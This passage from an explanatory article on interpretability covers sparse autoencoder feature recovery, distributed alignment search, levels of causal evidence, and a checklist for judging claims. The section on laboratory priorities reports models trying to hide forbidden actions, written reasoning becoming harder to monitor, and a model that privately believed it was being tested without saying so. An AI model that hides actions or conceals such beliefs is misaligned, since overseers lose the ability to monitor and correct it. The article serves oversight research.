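In the good SAE, the median removal score was 134, so removing a typical feature affected its target far more than anything else. But 2 of the 22 recovered features were never active in 500 samples that contained the true feature, even with cosine similarities above 0.999. In the poor SAE, 3 of the 18 were never active.

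The much higher figure of 77% (17 of 22) in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE. It covers all matches, most of which appear to have missed the 0.90 threshold. The later figures of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 better show what happens among features that pass it.

All five features were inactive for the same reason. The small network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The SAE learned one direction for both but allowed only positive strengths, so it responded to one feature and never to the other. If we ignore the sign, that direction matches both features almost perfectly. Requiring the signs to agree would have excluded all five cases.

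These directions were still useful for steering. When Bal forced an inactive SAE feature to a negative value, the matching output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A direction can therefore be good for controlling a concept but useless for monitoring it, so researchers need to test each use separately.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated them from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that passed, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matches was never active. The median removal score was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so even the matches that passed may have had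 little specific effect.

### Distributed alignment search

Even a correct feature can have side effects. In the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃, changing y₁ should change y₂ and y₃, so a perfect feature for y₁ would have poor selectivity. Some of the side effects in Mueller and colleagues' test might reflect associations that the models really use. For example, a model trained on ordinary text could reasonably treat the past tense as a sign of fiction. To judge an effect, researchers have to say in advance which effects they expect.

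Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from such a prediction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network might solve a task. DAS then searches for a part of the activation that behaves like one of the variables in that model.

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first calculates S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Its activation at some layer has two entries:

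h₁ = (S + c)/√2
h₂ = (S − c)/√2

The rest of the network outputs √2 × h₁, which equals S + c. Take two inputs:

| | a, b, c | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Source input | 5, 1, 2 | 6 | 8 |

If the hypothesis is right, replacing S in the base run with its value from the source run should give 6 + 4 = 10. Copying h₁ from the source run gives 8, and copying h₂ leaves the output at 7, so neither entry is S. Rotating the activation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = S and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = c. Copying only the coordinate for S gives 10, as predicted.

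DAS learns the rotation from many such pairs of inputs:

1. Start with a random rotation, and assign one or more of the new coordinates to the variable S.
2. Copy those coordinates from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish its computation.
3. Compare the output with the one that the causal model predicts.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the two agree more often. The network's own weights do not change.

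The usual score is the share of new input pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. Unlike an SAE, DAS is trained on the effects of interventions, so it does not reward directions that merely correlate with S. It can also assign several coordinates to one variable, which helps with concepts that need more than one direction. The causal model predicts the expected side effects, so they are not a problem.

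But DAS can find only variables that somebody has thought of, so it would not reveal an unexpected concept behind a model's refusals, though an SAE might. A rotation also keeps the new coordinates perpendicular, so DAS, like MERLiN, can have difficulty with variables whose directions overlap.

A high score does not prove that the network normally uses the direction either. Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 or 1 depending on a concept, but later layers ignore it. The second entry controls the output, but is 0 for every ordinary input. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from an activation of (1, 0) into one of (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes the output because the second entry is no longer 0. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* One warning sign is that an activation of (0, 1) never occurs naturally.

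### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about features arise because researchers make a stronger kind of claim than their experiment supports. They distinguish three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causality. For a direction that seems related to refusal, the levels are:

| Level | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the direction predict whether the model refuses? | A probe on labelled prompts |
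| Intervention | Does changing the direction change how often the model refuses? | Steering or removal over many prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular harmful answer have been a refusal if the direction had been different? | A causal model that specifies what stays fixed |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. For example, a probe might predict refusal from a direction because an earlier concept, such as violence, affects both, even if the direction itself has no effect on refusal.

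Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. If a model refuses whenever either of two internal signals is on, switching on one signal causes a refusal, but removing that signal does not stop the refusal when the other is on. A researcher who only tested switching the signal on might wrongly report that it is the only mechanism for refusal.

How precisely a method must recover a feature depends on how the feature will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying texts requires recovery only up to a linear map, since training can adjust the classifier's weights to compensate. Steering may require only separating a block of related coordinates from other concepts. Editing a single fact requires recovering individual variables.

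Researchers examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models to find out how common overstatement is. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example because a paper used a word such as "encodes" after a probing experiment. This does not mean that half the findings were wrong. The result depends on how the researchers assigned verbs to levels, and they acknowledge that some of these verbs may be conventions of the field.

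The main opposing view is that a tool that works needs no such guarantee. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved toward this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They note that probes built on SAE features have failed when the type of data changed.

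This reply is convincing about the need to test on new data, but less so about the need for identifiability theorems. The theorems rely on assumptions that are often harder to check in a language model than performance on new data. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures.

Another objection is that counterfactuals about *activations* are easier to establish than the three levels suggest. A researcher can run the same prompt twice with the randomness held fixed and change one activation in the second run, which shows directly what the model would have done. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Counterfactuals about *concepts* remain difficult, because the researcher still has to show that the edit changed only the intended concept, such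 as perceived danger.

### How laboratories weigh these tools

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from mainly seeking a full account of how a model's components produce its behaviour to favouring work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is that the company has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

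According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

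As with SAEs, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The two models could in principle use wording that means something different to them than to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and checked their audit findings with independent methods.

A recovered feature is useful for monitoring if it reliably activates when the model is about to misbehave, even if it is only a by-product of the cause. But explaining why a model misbehaved, or changing one tendency without affecting others, requires evidence from interventions.

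Some researchers doubt that unmixing is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without an SAE. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model seemed interpretable, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds widely, researchers could skip the recovery step, but they would still have to test the effects of changing a neuron.

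### A checklist for published claims

Lee (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argues that claims about the inside of a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reader can apply this standard to a claim about a feature by asking:

1. Does the paper claim that the feature predicts a concept, controls it, or is what the model normally uses? Does the experiment test that claim?
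2. Does the feature reappear in other training runs, and does it do better than raw neurons, random features and a simple probe?
3. If the evidence is a correlation, how strongly do the true variables correlate with one another, and how well would a mixture of them score?
4. Is the feature active when the concept is present, and inactive when it is absent?
5. When the researchers changed the feature, did they measure other concepts too, and had they said which of those should change?
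6. Did they try both adding and removing the feature, at strengths that occur in ordinary text?
7. How uncertain is the measured effect? Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that a single number may reflect a small sample or choices that researchers made during the evaluation.
8. Did the researchers predict the result on a new kind of text before testing it?
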